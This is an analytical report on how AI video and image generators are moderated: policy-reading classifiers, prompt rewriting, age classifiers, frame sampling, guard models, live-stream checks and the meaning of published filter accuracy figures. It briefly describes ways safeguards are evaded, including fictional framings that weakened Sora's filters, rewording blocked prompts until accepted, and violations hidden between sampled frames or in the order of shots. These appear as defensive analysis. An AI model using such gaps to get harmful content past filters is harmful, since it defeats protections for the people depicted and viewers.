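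All these classifiers still learn from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier infers the rules from similarities among examples that people have labelled as violations, without being given the policy itself. If the company changes a rule, some of the old labels become wrong, so people have to relabel examples and engineers have to retrain the model.

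Newer classifiers take the written policy as input along with each piece of content they check, so a team can change the rules by editing a document. Suppose a video service bans all blood and later decides to allow fake blood in comedy sketches. To update a conventional classifier, the team would need to find and relabel many examples before retraining. If the classifier takes the policy as input, the team could instead add an exception, test the new wording on some labelled prompts and start using it the same day.

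OpenAI's image generator shows the same shift. In April 2026, text classifiers did the first check on a request. OpenAI's September system card describes checks by a language model instead.

### How a classifier learns to read a policy

A language model trained on a lot of text about hate speech may apply its general idea of what counts as hateful instead of the policy it is given. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and Willner of the moderation company Zentropi trained their model, CoPE, on the same texts many times with different policies and contradictory labels. For example, a strict hate speech policy might ban subtle slights against many groups, while a permissive one might ban only violent threats against a few. A rude remark would then violate the first policy but not the second, so the model could label it correctly in both cases only by using the policy.

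This training works only if the policies are clear enough that each text has one right label. To find ambiguous wording, the team used a method it calls binocular labelling. A person wrote a policy, and a language model paraphrased it. An automated labelling tool then applied both versions to the same texts. When the labels differed, the wording was probably the cause, so people reviewed those cases and revised the policy. They repeated the process until the labels from the two versions agreed with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low.

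Each policy defined the type of harm, listed what was forbidden and what was exempt, and gave borderline examples. The team made four variants of one moderate policy, some stricter and some more permissive. In some subject areas, it then made several more versions of each by changing small details, such as which groups a rule protected. This produced roughly 15 to 25 policies for the same collection of texts.

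CoPE has 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and is small enough to run on a single graphics card. It answers with a 0 or 1 in less than a fifth of a second. On the team's own hate speech test, its F1 score was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. On a public hate speech test, both scored 84%. CoPE's lowest score was 73%, for harassment, where GPT-4o scored 30% because it missed most of the violations. Apart from the public hate speech test and the toxicity testing, which used outside datasets, the comparisons relied on the developers' own data, so independent tests on other companies' policies would be more convincing.

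The first CoPE handled only text. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, the documentation for a version released in May 2026, describes a model that can apply one written policy to text, images and video. The model's average F1 score across seven categories was 0.82, compared with 0.78 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. However, it found only 56% of violations in the violence category, a weakness that would matter to a video service, though 96% of the items it flagged there were real violations. GPT-5.4 found 90% of the violations in that category, but about half of its flags were wrong.

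These results also cover only text. Zentropi says it knows of no standard test for how well models apply custom policies to images. *Towards Policy Adaptive Image* (Piao, 2026) notes that developers usually build and test image filters under a single fixed policy. So there is good evidence that policy-reading classifiers can check prompts, but much less that they can check uploads.

A written policy can be quite narrow. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* describes one for CoPE that covers requests to alter photographs of real people, such as by changing their clothes or bodies, but not requests for new images of fictional characters. The policy is meant to cover several languages, but CoPE's developers have tested the model only on US English, so its accuracy in other languages is unknown.

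Filters cannot apply some rules, however well written. The CoPE team avoided policies that depended on whether a claim was true or what its author intended. Many of the hardest decisions about video, such as the one about the neighbour and the parcel, depend on truth or intent.

### Adding reasoning, and what it costs

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a written policy, but it reasons through the case before answering. A moderator can read this reasoning to see how the model interpreted the rule. OpenAI released two versions that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), both handle only text, so a video service could use them for prompts but not for uploaded photographs. An internal counterpart, Safety Reasoner, can also judge images. OpenAI trained it by rewarding decisions that matched those of human experts, and used it in Sora 2.

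In one test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right for every policy. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%. The strict scoring partly explains the low figures, but a company probably still shouldn't expect reliable results from giving a model its whole rulebook at once.

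OpenAI found that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could do better on complex risks than one that reads the policy. A company with a stable rule and plenty of labelled data may therefore prefer the conventional method. Policy-reading models are most useful for new risks, where the rules are still changing and there are few examples to learn from.

Reasoning also takes time and computing power. ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, notes that reasoning models can produce hundreds of words or word fragments for each decision, whereas CoPE produces one digit. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total computing power.

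In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI limits computation by running a small, fast classifier first and sending only the content it flags to Safety Reasoner, a larger model. The classifier needs high recall because any content it misses never reaches Safety Reasoner. Its precision matters less because Safety Reasoner can clear content flagged by mistake.

OpenAI often launches products with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Policy-reading models make these adjustments easier, but testing is still necessary. Zentropi warns customers that thresholds from the first CoPE won't work unchanged on the second, because the newer model tends to be more confident in its answers. Customers may also need to reword their policies, since the two models can interpret the same text differently.

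### Rewriting the prompt

OpenAI used the language model that rewrote Sora's prompts to enforce some of its rules as well as to improve the videos. The model replaced the names of public figures with specific attributes, so a politician's name might become "a middle-aged man in a dark suit". If a user named a living artist, a separate rewrite was supposed to prevent close imitation of that artist's style.

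OpenAI's policy on artists was a compromise. The company acknowledged both the long tradition of artists building on each other's styles and the concerns of those whose work Sora might imitate. Refusing every prompt that named an artist would have blocked many harmless requests. Rewriting the prompt instead meant that a user could still get a melancholy street scene, but not in the named artist's style.

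The main weakness is that a prompt can still identify a person after the name is removed. For example, describing a famous politician's hair, clothes and office may produce a recognisable likeness. Rewriting can also give users something other than what they asked for without their knowing why, which is frustrating when the request was legitimate.

A service that rewrites prompts is safest if it checks both the original and the rewritten version. The original shows what the user wanted, and the rewritten version is what the video model will receive, including any details the rewriting model has added. In its tests of Sora, OpenAI applied some of its classifiers to the rewritten prompts.

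Google's Veo has a similar feature. Vercel, a cloud company whose software connects developers to video models, documents a setting called "enhancePrompt" that uses Gemini to improve the user's prompt.

### Sora's under-18 classifier

OpenAI built a classifier for Sora that predicted whether an image showed someone under 18 and whether the accompanying text referred to a minor. The system's response depended on where the child appeared.

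Sora did not generate videos from uploaded images that seemed to show a real child. If only the text prompt mentioned a child, Sora could still generate the video but applied much stricter thresholds for sexual content, violence and self-harm. For example, a user could ask for a video of a child blowing out birthday candles but couldn't animate a photograph of their own daughter doing it. As with nudity, the stricter rule for uploads makes sense because a child described in text is usually invented.

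In the tests described earlier, the classifier often mistook permitted drawings of children for realistic pictures. OpenAI accepted these errors because it preferred to be cautious. The company also acknowledged that models that estimate age can be racially biased and may systematically underestimate the age of people from some groups. Sora would then reject photographs of adults from those groups more often.

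For Sora 2, OpenAI replaced the ban on animating such uploads with the tighter thresholds mentioned earlier, which also covered users' recordings of themselves. A complete ban would have been awkward for an app that accepted teenagers and invited them to appear in their own videos. The new rule let them take part but relied more on later filters to catch harmful results.

### What developers can adjust

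Companies that use video models through an API, a connection between their software and the model, can sometimes change how strict the filters are. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describes the options for Veo. The "personGeneration" setting controls whether videos may show people. To generate videos of children, a developer must choose "allow_all" and have a project that Google has approved for this purpose. Photorealistic videos of prominent people also require approval.

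A user in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, a thread on Google's developer forum, wrote that developers in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa could use only the "allow_adult" setting for Veo 3 and 3.1.

When Veo blocks a request, it returns a numerical code for the category, such as violence or hate. These codes help developers understand why a request was blocked, as the forum post *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard* illustrates. A developer wanted to animate a picture of a grandfather and grandson on a forest path for an advertisement. Veo blocked the picture, even though one of Google's image models had generated it and the developer had chosen the most permissive settings. It also blocked a text prompt after the developer had removed all references to people.

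The developer called this a false positive, which may be only partly correct. Google lists both error codes under the child category, and "allow_all" also requires an approved project. If the project lacked approval, rejecting the picture was correct under Google's rules, however harmless the picture was. The refusal of the text prompt is harder to explain, since the prompt apparently no longer mentioned a child.

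Runway offers a narrower choice. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that gives developers access to Runway's models, documents a setting called "public_figure_threshold". The default is "auto", and "low" makes the filter less strict about recognisable public figures. A developer making political satire might need "low", but it also makes deceptive videos of politicians easier to produce. The setting is safer than a single control for everything because it doesn't change the thresholds for nudity or violence.

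According to Runway's *Content Moderation System*, Runway checks every part of a request and charges the same for a blocked video as for a successful one. The charge discourages people from testing the filter by trial and error, but customers also pay when the filter blocks a harmless request. Runway advises developers to avoid suspension by filtering requests themselves, if necessary, before sending them to Runway, since one developer's account may carry requests from thousands of users.

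## How is a generated video checked?

An output filter can check the video itself, but a 20-second clip at 24 frames per second contains 480 images and often a soundtrack. Checking all of it carefully would be expensive and keep the user waiting, so companies and researchers look for ways to check less without missing much.

### Why approving the prompt is not enough

Harmless requests can often produce harmful videos. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote 130 requests for ordinary footage of risky subjects, such as an amateur boxing match, a slaughterhouse line filmed for a report on the food industry, and a life drawing class. They gave these to an open video model without filters. Automated detectors found harmful content in 23.8% of the videos, compared with 2.7% for everyday prompts, which was about the detectors' error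 rate.

Some of the flagged videos may have shown nothing worse than a nude model in an art class, which some services would allow. A prompt filter couldn't have separated the acceptable videos from the gory ones, because nobody had asked for gore. The prompt filter in the experiment still blocked 20.8% of these requests.

Other prompts hide what the user wants. OpenAI's red teamers found that certain fictional settings weakened the first Sora's safeguards against sexual content until the company added further protections. Cao and colleagues took 366 harmful requests that a language model had blocked and asked the same model to reword them. Within eight attempts per request, the model accepted reworded versions of 154. The rewording also made the videos milder, with an average of 15 harmful frames out of 81, compared with 46 for the original requests. An output filter can still catch those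 frames, because the rewording disguises only the prompt.

### Sampling frames

The first Sora's output filters checked two frames per second of video for child safety violations and one per second for deceptive election content. Because each sampled frame is an image, OpenAI could reuse an image classifier it had built for DALL·E. Human reviewers also checked for child safety violations.

A violating shot can fall between two sampled frames. At two frames per second, the filter checks one frame every 0.5 seconds. If a violating shot lasts 0.2 seconds and is equally likely to begin at any moment, the chance that a sampled frame lands inside it is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. At one frame per second, the chance falls to 20%. A shot at least as long as the gap between samples will always be sampled, although the classifier may still fail to recognise it. Viewers would hardly notice a 0.2-second shot,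 but anyone can pause the video and save the frame, which matters a great deal if it is a sexual image of a child or a real person.

*SANA-Streaming* (2026), a paper on a real-time video editor, suggests checking frames from the beginning, middle and end of a video. In a 20-second clip, this could leave gaps of almost 10 seconds between checked frames. The paper also suggests using text-recognition software to find unsafe or private text in the picture, such as a home address on a sign. A classifier for nudity or gore would not detect such text.

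Sampling more frames makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames, and one flagged frame is enough to block a clip. At two frames per second, a 20-second clip yields 40 frames. If the errors were independent, a harmless clip would have a 96.1% chance (0.999^40) of passing all 40 checks, so the filter would wrongly block about 3.9% of harmless clips. Checking all 480 frames would raise this to about 38%.

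A classifier's errors on real videos are not independent, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. If it mistakes a red scarf for blood in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake half a second later. That clip may cause 20 false alarms but counts as only one blocked clip, and most other clips cause none. The true share of wrongly blocked clips should therefore lie between 0.1%, the share if all the frames in a clip were identical, and 3.9%.

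The results of Cao and colleagues fit this explanation. An image classifier that checked two frames per second wrongly stopped 0.9% of harmless videos. If the errors on different frames were independent, checking 16 frames per second would have raised this to more than 6%, but the actual figure was 1.3%. The two measured percentages are rough, since they represent only two and three videos out of 225.

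The similarity between frames also limits the benefit of extra checks, because a classifier that misses a violation in one frame will often miss it in the next. Checking 16 frames per second instead of 2 reduced the number of harmful frames that got through from 12.1 to 9.4 per video.

A company can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames before it blocks a clip. *VBench++* (2024), a set of tests for comparing video models, counts a video as unsafe only if more than half of its frames are. This rule would be far too lenient in a product, since it would allow nine seconds of gore in a 20-second clip.

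### What single frames miss

Some violations do not appear in any single frame. For example, the same frames of a person on a bridge railing can show a suicide attempt in one order and a rescue in the reverse order. A filter that scores each frame separately and uses the highest score gives both videos the same score.

Yuxin Cao, the lead author of the streaming study, also led a study of this problem, *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used open models to generate videos of harmful actions and ran them through a filter that checked 8 of each video's 97 frames. They then showed 110 people the harmful videos that passed, along with harmless ones for comparison. Each person saw the videos in only one form.

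| What people saw | Harmful videos they would block | Harmless videos they would block |
|---|---|---|
| Video in the original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight still frames | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Video with shuffled frames | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Video in reverse | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| A single frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

The eight stills were almost as informative as the video, so a filter may not need smooth motion as long as it receives enough frames together and in the right order.

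Checking more frames separately would have caught only some of the 107 harmful videos that passed. Of these, 35 contained an unsafe frame that the filter had not sampled, but in the other 72, every frame passed. A more capable model was given 29 of those 72 videos and did little better with one frame at a time, flagging 24% of them. An experimental detector that considered the order of frames scored the original video above a shuffled one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the team had used the same model to select the harmful videos, which gave the detector an advantage.

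The filter in this study was reconstructed from public tools, so commercial services may do better. Chance also affected the results. For 32% of the harmful concepts, only one of two attempts produced a harmful video that passed the filter.

Editing can also create a harmful meaning from harmless shots. A propaganda film might cut from migrants arriving at a station to rats in a sewer. Sound can do the same, for instance when a narrator talks about an infestation while the migrants are on screen.

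Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated 9,725 videos to study this kind of content in *Distributed Implicit Harm*. One author works on Kuaishou's Kling. In a test with 20 people, those who watched whole videos judged more than 96% of the harmful ones to be harmful, while those who saw only the separate parts did so less than 5% of the time.

AI models did much worse with the whole videos. Among harmful videos whose meaning depended on the sequence of shots, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 17.9% without guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 20.7% and GPT-5.4 11.2%. Giving Gemini a list of harm categories raised its result to 44.3%, and none of the more than 30 models reached 45%. Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.4 correctly accepted at least 97% of the harmless videos, so they had not simply misunderstood the task. Models made the same kind of mistake with videos collected from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

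Training on the new dataset raised detection by more than 60 percentage points for the best of the retrained models, without making them worse on harmless videos. The training and test videos came from the same process, which probably made the test easier. Still, such a large improvement suggests that the models were capable of making the connection but had lacked suitable examples.

### How Sora 2 checked speech and context

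For Sora 2, OpenAI checked audio transcripts and scene descriptions, which can reveal some of what single frames miss. A text classifier can detect a spoken threat or slur in a transcript. But a transcript doesn't capture how the speaker sounds, so it can't show that a clip imitates a particular politician's voice, and it may also leave out screams or gunshots.

A scene description can put events in order, which makes "a man climbs over the railing and jumps" easy to distinguish from "a man climbs back to safety". But a text classifier can't detect anything that the description leaves out. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) tested five leading models that summarise videos and found that, in most tests, they failed to mention clearly visible harmful content more than 90% of the time. The researchers had inserted this content to expose weaknesses, so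 the figure would probably be lower for ordinary clips. They attributed the omissions partly to sparse frame sampling and partly to the loss of detail within each frame.

OpenAI also ran its reasoning monitor on the finished video, alongside classifiers for child sexual abuse material. As with prompts and uploads, checking images and sound together can catch combinations that separate checks would miss, such as a woman in front of a bank's logo and a voice asking customers to confirm their passwords. OpenAI did not disclose how many frames the monitor received or whether it also received the soundtrack.

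AI models still have difficulty judging sound and picture together. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked three general-purpose models to judge generated videos with sound. All three agreed on only 62.29% of the videos, so at least one was wrong in more than a third of cases. The models also missed harm that arose from the combination of sound and picture. Three human experts agreed on 96.26% of the videos, and the team based its results on the experts' judgements instead.

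### Models designed to judge videos

Since 2024, researchers have developed guard models, which specialise in judging content against safety rules. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early one for video. The model uses a small network to divide a video into events and takes one frame from each, instead of sampling frames at regular intervals. This saves computing power and works if unsafe behaviour continues throughout an event, as it usually does in a fight. However, a single frame can't show how an event develops. The model then considers each written rule separately and discards the parts of the picture that have little to do with that rule. It returns a description of the video, the rules broken and an explanation.

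Later guard models also cover sound. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes models that reason about text, images, video and audio. In *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained similar models on 181,000 examples. They first taught the models to explain their decisions, then rewarded correct decisions and discouraged unnecessarily long reasoning.

*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast check with a slow one, much as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. The fast check is a small classifier that reads the internal signals of a model as it processes the video. If the classifier is at least 90% confident, its answer is final. Otherwise, another model writes captions for the frames, and SafeLens uses these and the classifier's scores to reason through the policy. The slow check takes about 5 seconds, but the whole system averaged 1.76 seconds per video.

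Nahin and colleagues trained SafeLens on 48,000 of the two million videos in SafeWatch's dataset. A spot check had revealed wrong labels, so they estimated how each training video would affect the model's performance on other videos and removed those they expected to lower it. The table shows the percentage of AI-generated test videos that each model put in the right category.

| Category | SafeLens | SafeWatch | GPT-5.4 |
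|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 92.3% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Abuse | 62.3% | 30.4% | 28.3% |
| Violence | 65.7% | 71.1% | 84.1% |
| Misinformation | 76.4% | 50.2% | 16.4% |
| Illegal | 70.5% | 23.1% | 52.6% |
| Extreme | 89.8% | 62.9% | 47.6% |
| Safe | 79.5% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.5% | 59.1% |

SafeLens had the best average, but a video service might still prefer one of the others. SafeLens mistook about a fifth of the safe videos for harmful ones, more than twice the error rate of SafeWatch or GPT-5.4. On a service where most videos are harmless, it would wrongly refuse many of them. The fast check alone got 87.6% of the safe videos right, so adding the slow check caught more violations but also raised more false alarms.

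Guard models also tend to do best on their own developers' tests. *OmniGuard* reports better results than earlier guard models, but its larger model averaged only 47.5% in the SafeLens comparison. A company would need to test a guard model on its own rules and videos before relying on it.

### Stopping a video before it is finished

A service that uses a diffusion model may be able to stop a harmful video before using all the computing power needed to make it, because rough shapes can emerge from the static well before the last step.

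Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, tested this idea on three open video models. They started with 2,112 possibly unsafe videos from one of the models, and 403 people helped them identify the 937 that were unsafe. The team trained classifiers to recognise unsafe videos from the unfinished results at each of 50 steps. The system checked the results of a chosen number of early steps and stopped generating the video if enough of them looked unsafe. The table shows the best accuracy for each model.

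| Steps checked | MagicTime | AnimateDiff | VideoCrafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 85% | 72% |
| 5 | 91% | 91% | 84% |
| 20 | 99% | 92% | 91% |

Stopping after 5 of the 50 steps would save about nine-tenths of the computing power. VideoCrafter was harder to judge early because its first step still produced chaotic images. Even after 20 steps, the most accurate settings wrongly stopped between 2% and 13% of harmless videos, depending on the model. That error rate is too high for a final decision, but a company could use the early warning to trigger a closer check.

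More recent work has concentrated on image generators. *FlowGuard* (2026) turns the unfinished result into a rough picture for a classifier to examine. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) instead reads signals inside the generator at steps 5, 10 and 15, without producing a picture. This reduced generation time by more than 60% for the requests it stopped. The method could save more computation on video, which takes more to generate, but it requires access to the inside of the model, which a business that rents a video model through an API usually doesn't have.

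### Checking a live stream

Runway's system for live video halts the stream if it finds a violation, and it has to work very quickly. McDowell described it in September 2026, as Runway was preparing to release more powerful real-time models. Runway still checks the user's input first, but must do so faster than usual because the user expects the stream to start quickly.

CoPE-B, the newer of Zentropi's policy-reading classifiers, checks the frames. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them at a time, so it runs about as fast as a much smaller model. A review takes less than half a second on average.

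In Runway's tests, the input check blocked most problematic content. Borderline requests were more likely to pass, and some produced glimpses of forbidden content, such as a woman's nipples, before the stream stopped. At 24 frames per second, half a second of exposure is 12 frames, and some reviews presumably take longer than average.

The whole video still needs a final check, because a frame that seems acceptable on its own may break a rule in context. The user may see a violation that depends on the order of events before this check runs, but the check can prevent it from spreading. Focusing on preventing spread is sensible when the main victim would be someone shown in the video. It does less for a teenager who sees something disturbing, and it can't stop anyone from recording the screen. Runway has not published how often the system halts harmless streams.

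The streaming study by Cao and colleagues suggests a way to reduce exposure. Their system divides a five-second stream into seven chunks. Before each chunk becomes visible, a small guard takes about 2 milliseconds to read the generator's internal signals. If the guard flags a chunk, the system holds it back and shows it only if it passes a check by a slower video-language model. The table compares this method with simpler ones on 599 streams.

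| Method | Harmful frames shown per unsafe request | Frames checked per harmless stream | Harmless streams stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 46.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Image classifier, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 11.0 | 0.9% |
| Image classifier, 16 frames per second | 9.36 | 80.3 | 1.3% |
| Video-language model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 | 1.8% |
| Video-language model on flagged chunks | 2.35 | 5.3 | 0.4% |

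Checking only the flagged chunks was almost as safe as checking all of them, and it required about one-fifteenth as many frame checks on harmless streams. The delay averaged 0.14 seconds per stream. When the team ran a similar number of checks on randomly chosen chunks, viewers saw 37.2 harmful frames, which suggests the guard was flagging the right chunks.

The video-language model had also helped to define which frames counted as harmful, so the results could have been biased in its favour. To test this, 50 people reviewed 790 chunks, including every chunk of 70 streams. By their judgement, those 70 streams showed an average of 48.6 frames after the harm began if nothing stopped them, 3.1 with the guard, and 1.2 with a check on every chunk.

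The guard worked less well on requests that did not mention the harm explicitly. It reduced exposure from 7.9 frames to 3.3, while an ordinary image classifier at two frames per second reduced it to 2.1. When a harmless prompt changed to a harmful one during the stream, viewers saw 6.6 harmful frames with the guard, compared with 1.5 when the video-language model checked every chunk. The guard reacted late because the generator's memory still contained the harmless opening.

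Changing the scene as it unfolds is one of the main attractions of live video, so a service should check every new instruction and probably examine every chunk for a while afterwards. It should also count halted streams towards an account suspension, because each attempt can reveal a few frames before the stream stops. In the study, repeating the same prompt raised the total exposure from 2.5 frames to 8.3.

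## How is a filter's accuracy measured, and what do the published figures mean?

To measure how many violations a filter misses, a company needs examples whose correct labels it already knows. Live traffic doesn't supply them, because nobody has labelled the millions of videos that got through. Developers therefore build a test set, run the filter on it and count the errors. The resulting percentages depend heavily on the set's contents, and readers can easily mistake them for the share of harmful videos on a service.

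### How a test set is made

OpenAI built its test of Sora 2's filters from thousands of prompts gathered through red teaming. The company sorted them by use case and policy area, then ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which tries to fulfil every request. A model that refused or toned down the worst requests would have produced too few violating videos to test the filters. OpenAI graded the videos and turned them into an automated test. It then ran the product's filters over the frames, captions and audio transcripts, and compared the filters' decisions with the grades.

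To test the first Sora's filters, OpenAI combined prompts from early users and red teamers with others written by GPT-4. The early users' prompts reflected how people used the tool, while the artificial ones filled gaps where real examples were scarce, such as racy videos that nobody had meant to request. The filter for deceptive election content was tested only on artificial prompts, about 500 of them. Its recall was 98.23%, but it may be lower for requests from people, because language models tend to repeat themselves when they write hundreds of examples.

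The grades can be wrong too. In its April 2026 test of an image generator, OpenAI used an automated grader that graded each picture ten times and took the consensus. Repetition reduces random mistakes but not systematic ones. If the grader and the filters miss the same kind of violation, those pictures count as harmless and are left out of the recall calculation. The filters caught 658 of the 685 pictures that the grader labeled as violations, a recall of 96.1%. If both had missed another 50, the true recall would have been 658 out of 735, or about 90%.

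A test also becomes too easy if developers have already used it to adjust the filter. OpenAI tuned Sora 2's blocklists and thresholds in response to what its red teamers found, and the test prompts also came from red teaming. The company did not say whether it had set some prompts aside for the final test. If it hadn't, the filters may have scored well partly because OpenAI had already adjusted them to handle those prompts.

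### Sora 2's results

The first two columns of figures below are the ones OpenAI published. The last column is the second subtracted from 100%.

| Category | Violations blocked ("not_unsafe") | Permitted videos allowed ("not_overrefuse") | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, without likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 3.80% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 2.40% |
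| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 3.00% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 0.89% |

The self-harm filter missed the fewest violations and blocked the most permitted videos, which is what a low threshold would produce. A different threshold can't explain why the filters for sexual content did better on both measures when a video used someone's likeness. OpenAI ran additional classifiers on videos of real people, which may have helped. The test videos in that category may also have been easier to judge.

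OpenAI didn't state how many videos each category contained, so the decimals look more exact than they are. With 500 violating videos in a category, a measured recall of 96% would have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. The gap between violence and political persuasion could then easily be due to chance. The table also has no row for fraud, harassment or sexual content involving minors.

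The figures may also not cover the whole safety system. OpenAI labelled both columns "at output". In the system card for the first Sora, that label meant the result after all the checks, but the description of Sora 2's test mentions only checks on the video, its captions and its sound. If the test left out the prompt filter, the complete system would have missed fewer violations than the table shows, and probably blocked more permitted requests.

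### What happens when violations are rare

Developers put many violations in their test sets, but violations may be very rare on a real service, as hateful threats were in the traffic that OpenAI sampled for its 2022 text classifier.

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 0.1% would produce forbidden sexual content. Sora 2's rates for nudity without likeness would give these results:

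- Of the 1,000 violating videos, the filter blocks about 960 and misses about 40 (3.96%).
- Of the 999,000 permitted videos, it blocks about 38,000 (3.80%).

Only about 1 in 40 blocked videos would be a real violation, even though both published figures are above 96%. The table shows how much that fraction depends on the share of all videos that are violations, with the filter unchanged.

| Share of requests that break the rule | Violations missed | Permitted videos blocked | Precision |
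|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,960 | 34,200 | 74% |
| 1% | 396 | 37,620 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 37,962 | 2.5% |

A filter with 2.5% precision can still be worth having, since without it users would see 1,000 forbidden videos instead of 40. But the company shouldn't treat a single block as evidence that the user did something wrong. It could send blocked videos to a slower, more careful check. If that check cleared 90% of the permitted videos and 2% of the forbidden ones, about 3,800 permitted videos would remain blocked, and the number of forbidden videos reaching users would rise from 40 to about 59.

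Small changes in the false-block rate also matter more as a service grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people were creating 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that scale, each tenth of a percentage point in that rate would mean around 4 million wrongly blocked images a week.

However, the figure of 38,000 is probably too high for ordinary traffic. OpenAI did not explain where the permitted videos in its Sora 2 test came from. If they came from the same red-team prompts, many would have been harmless videos that resembled violations, such as a swimwear advertisement or a scene in a life drawing class. A filter is much less likely to block a video of a birthday party by mistake. Sora 2's results table gives this reading some support. If all five false-block rates for videos without a likeness applied to every harmless video, and the errors were independent,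 the filters would together block about 14% of harmless videos, which few users would tolerate.

### Sora's under-18 test

The test of Sora's under-18 classifier is easier to check because OpenAI published the counts. The 4,974 test images were in four groups, and the classifier was supposed to flag only the images of realistic children.

| Images | Number | Flagged | Accuracy as printed | Accuracy from the counts |
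|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 99.28% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 97.37% | 99.27% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

The classifier missed 34 of the realistic children. The counts also imply that OpenAI swapped the two adult accuracy figures. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.63% of the realistic adults, more than three times the 0.72% that the printed accuracy suggests.

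This misprint makes a large difference to adults who upload their own photographs. The published precision of 80.95% applies to a set in which almost a third of the images showed real children. If a service received 100,000 uploads, with 1% showing real minors and the rest showing real adults, the classifier would correctly flag about 979 minors and wrongly flag about 2,601 adults, for a precision of about 27%. The misprinted figure for adults would give 58%.

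OpenAI might reasonably accept having only 27% of rejections be correct, because wrongly rejecting a photograph inconveniences an adult, while animating a real child's photograph could do serious harm. But someone who read only the published precision might expect four out of five rejections to be correct, when nearly three-quarters would be mistakes.

### Why a second check may add little

Companies often justify a layered safety system by pointing out that a violation has to get past several layers. OpenAI's published figures for Sora allow a rough test of this argument. On prompts for nudity and suggestive content, the input checks had an accuracy of 97.25%, and the whole system, including the output checks, had 97.59%. All the samples were violations, so accuracy here is the same as recall, the share of violations caught.

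If an output check also missed 2.75% of violations, independently of the input check, the two together would miss about 0.08% (0.0275 × 0.0275). The published combined figure is 2.41%, around 30 times as high, so the output checks apparently caught few of the violations that the input checks had missed.

One possible reason is that OpenAI ran the same moderation classifier on inputs and outputs, so both checks may miss the same kinds of content. The samples that passed the first check were also the most difficult ones. A request that barely breaks the rule will often produce a video that barely breaks it, which is hard for any classifier to judge.

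Other explanations are less worrying. The video model may have turned some violating prompts into harmless videos, which the output filter would have correctly allowed but OpenAI's formula would have counted as failures. Some samples may have been wrongly labeled as violations. OpenAI didn't publish the output filter's recall on its own, so the filter's threshold may have been more lenient than assumed in the calculation.

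The sample was also small. With about 200 violating samples, a miss rate of 2.75% means five or six misses and a rate of 2.41% means about five, so the two published accuracies differ by less than one sample. If the system missed 5 out of 200, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. No single set of 150 to 250 samples could produce both published percentages from whole numbers of misses. OpenAI may have used sets of slightly different sizes for the two figures, which would make the comparison even less reliable.

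Chance alone probably doesn't explain the result, though. According to OpenAI's figures, the output check missed around five of the six samples that reached it. If it had a 2.75% chance of missing each violation independently, it would miss two or more of the six only about 1% of the time.

The two layers in the April 2026 image test worked much better together. OpenAI reported separately which violating pictures each layer would have caught, so readers can compare the overlap with what they would expect if the layers were independent.

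| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Missed by the prompt check | 156 | 242 |
| Missed by the image check | 87 | 107 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Expected to be missed by both if independent | 20 | 56 |

In thinking mode the overlap was almost exactly what it would be if the layers made mistakes independently, and in standard mode it was only slightly larger. The layers may have made different mistakes because one used text classifiers to check prompts and the other used a reasoning monitor to check pictures. The test shows that a second layer can catch most of what the first one misses. It covered still images in many policy areas, so it doesn't show that Sora's checks on nudity were as strong.

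### From recall to outcomes

The same image test produced two success rates, both reflecting the same 27 failures. The first was the recall of 96.1%. For the second, OpenAI counted how many of all 3,112 generated images were either harmless or blocked. That rate was higher, at 99.1%, because most of the adversarial prompts had not produced a violating image.

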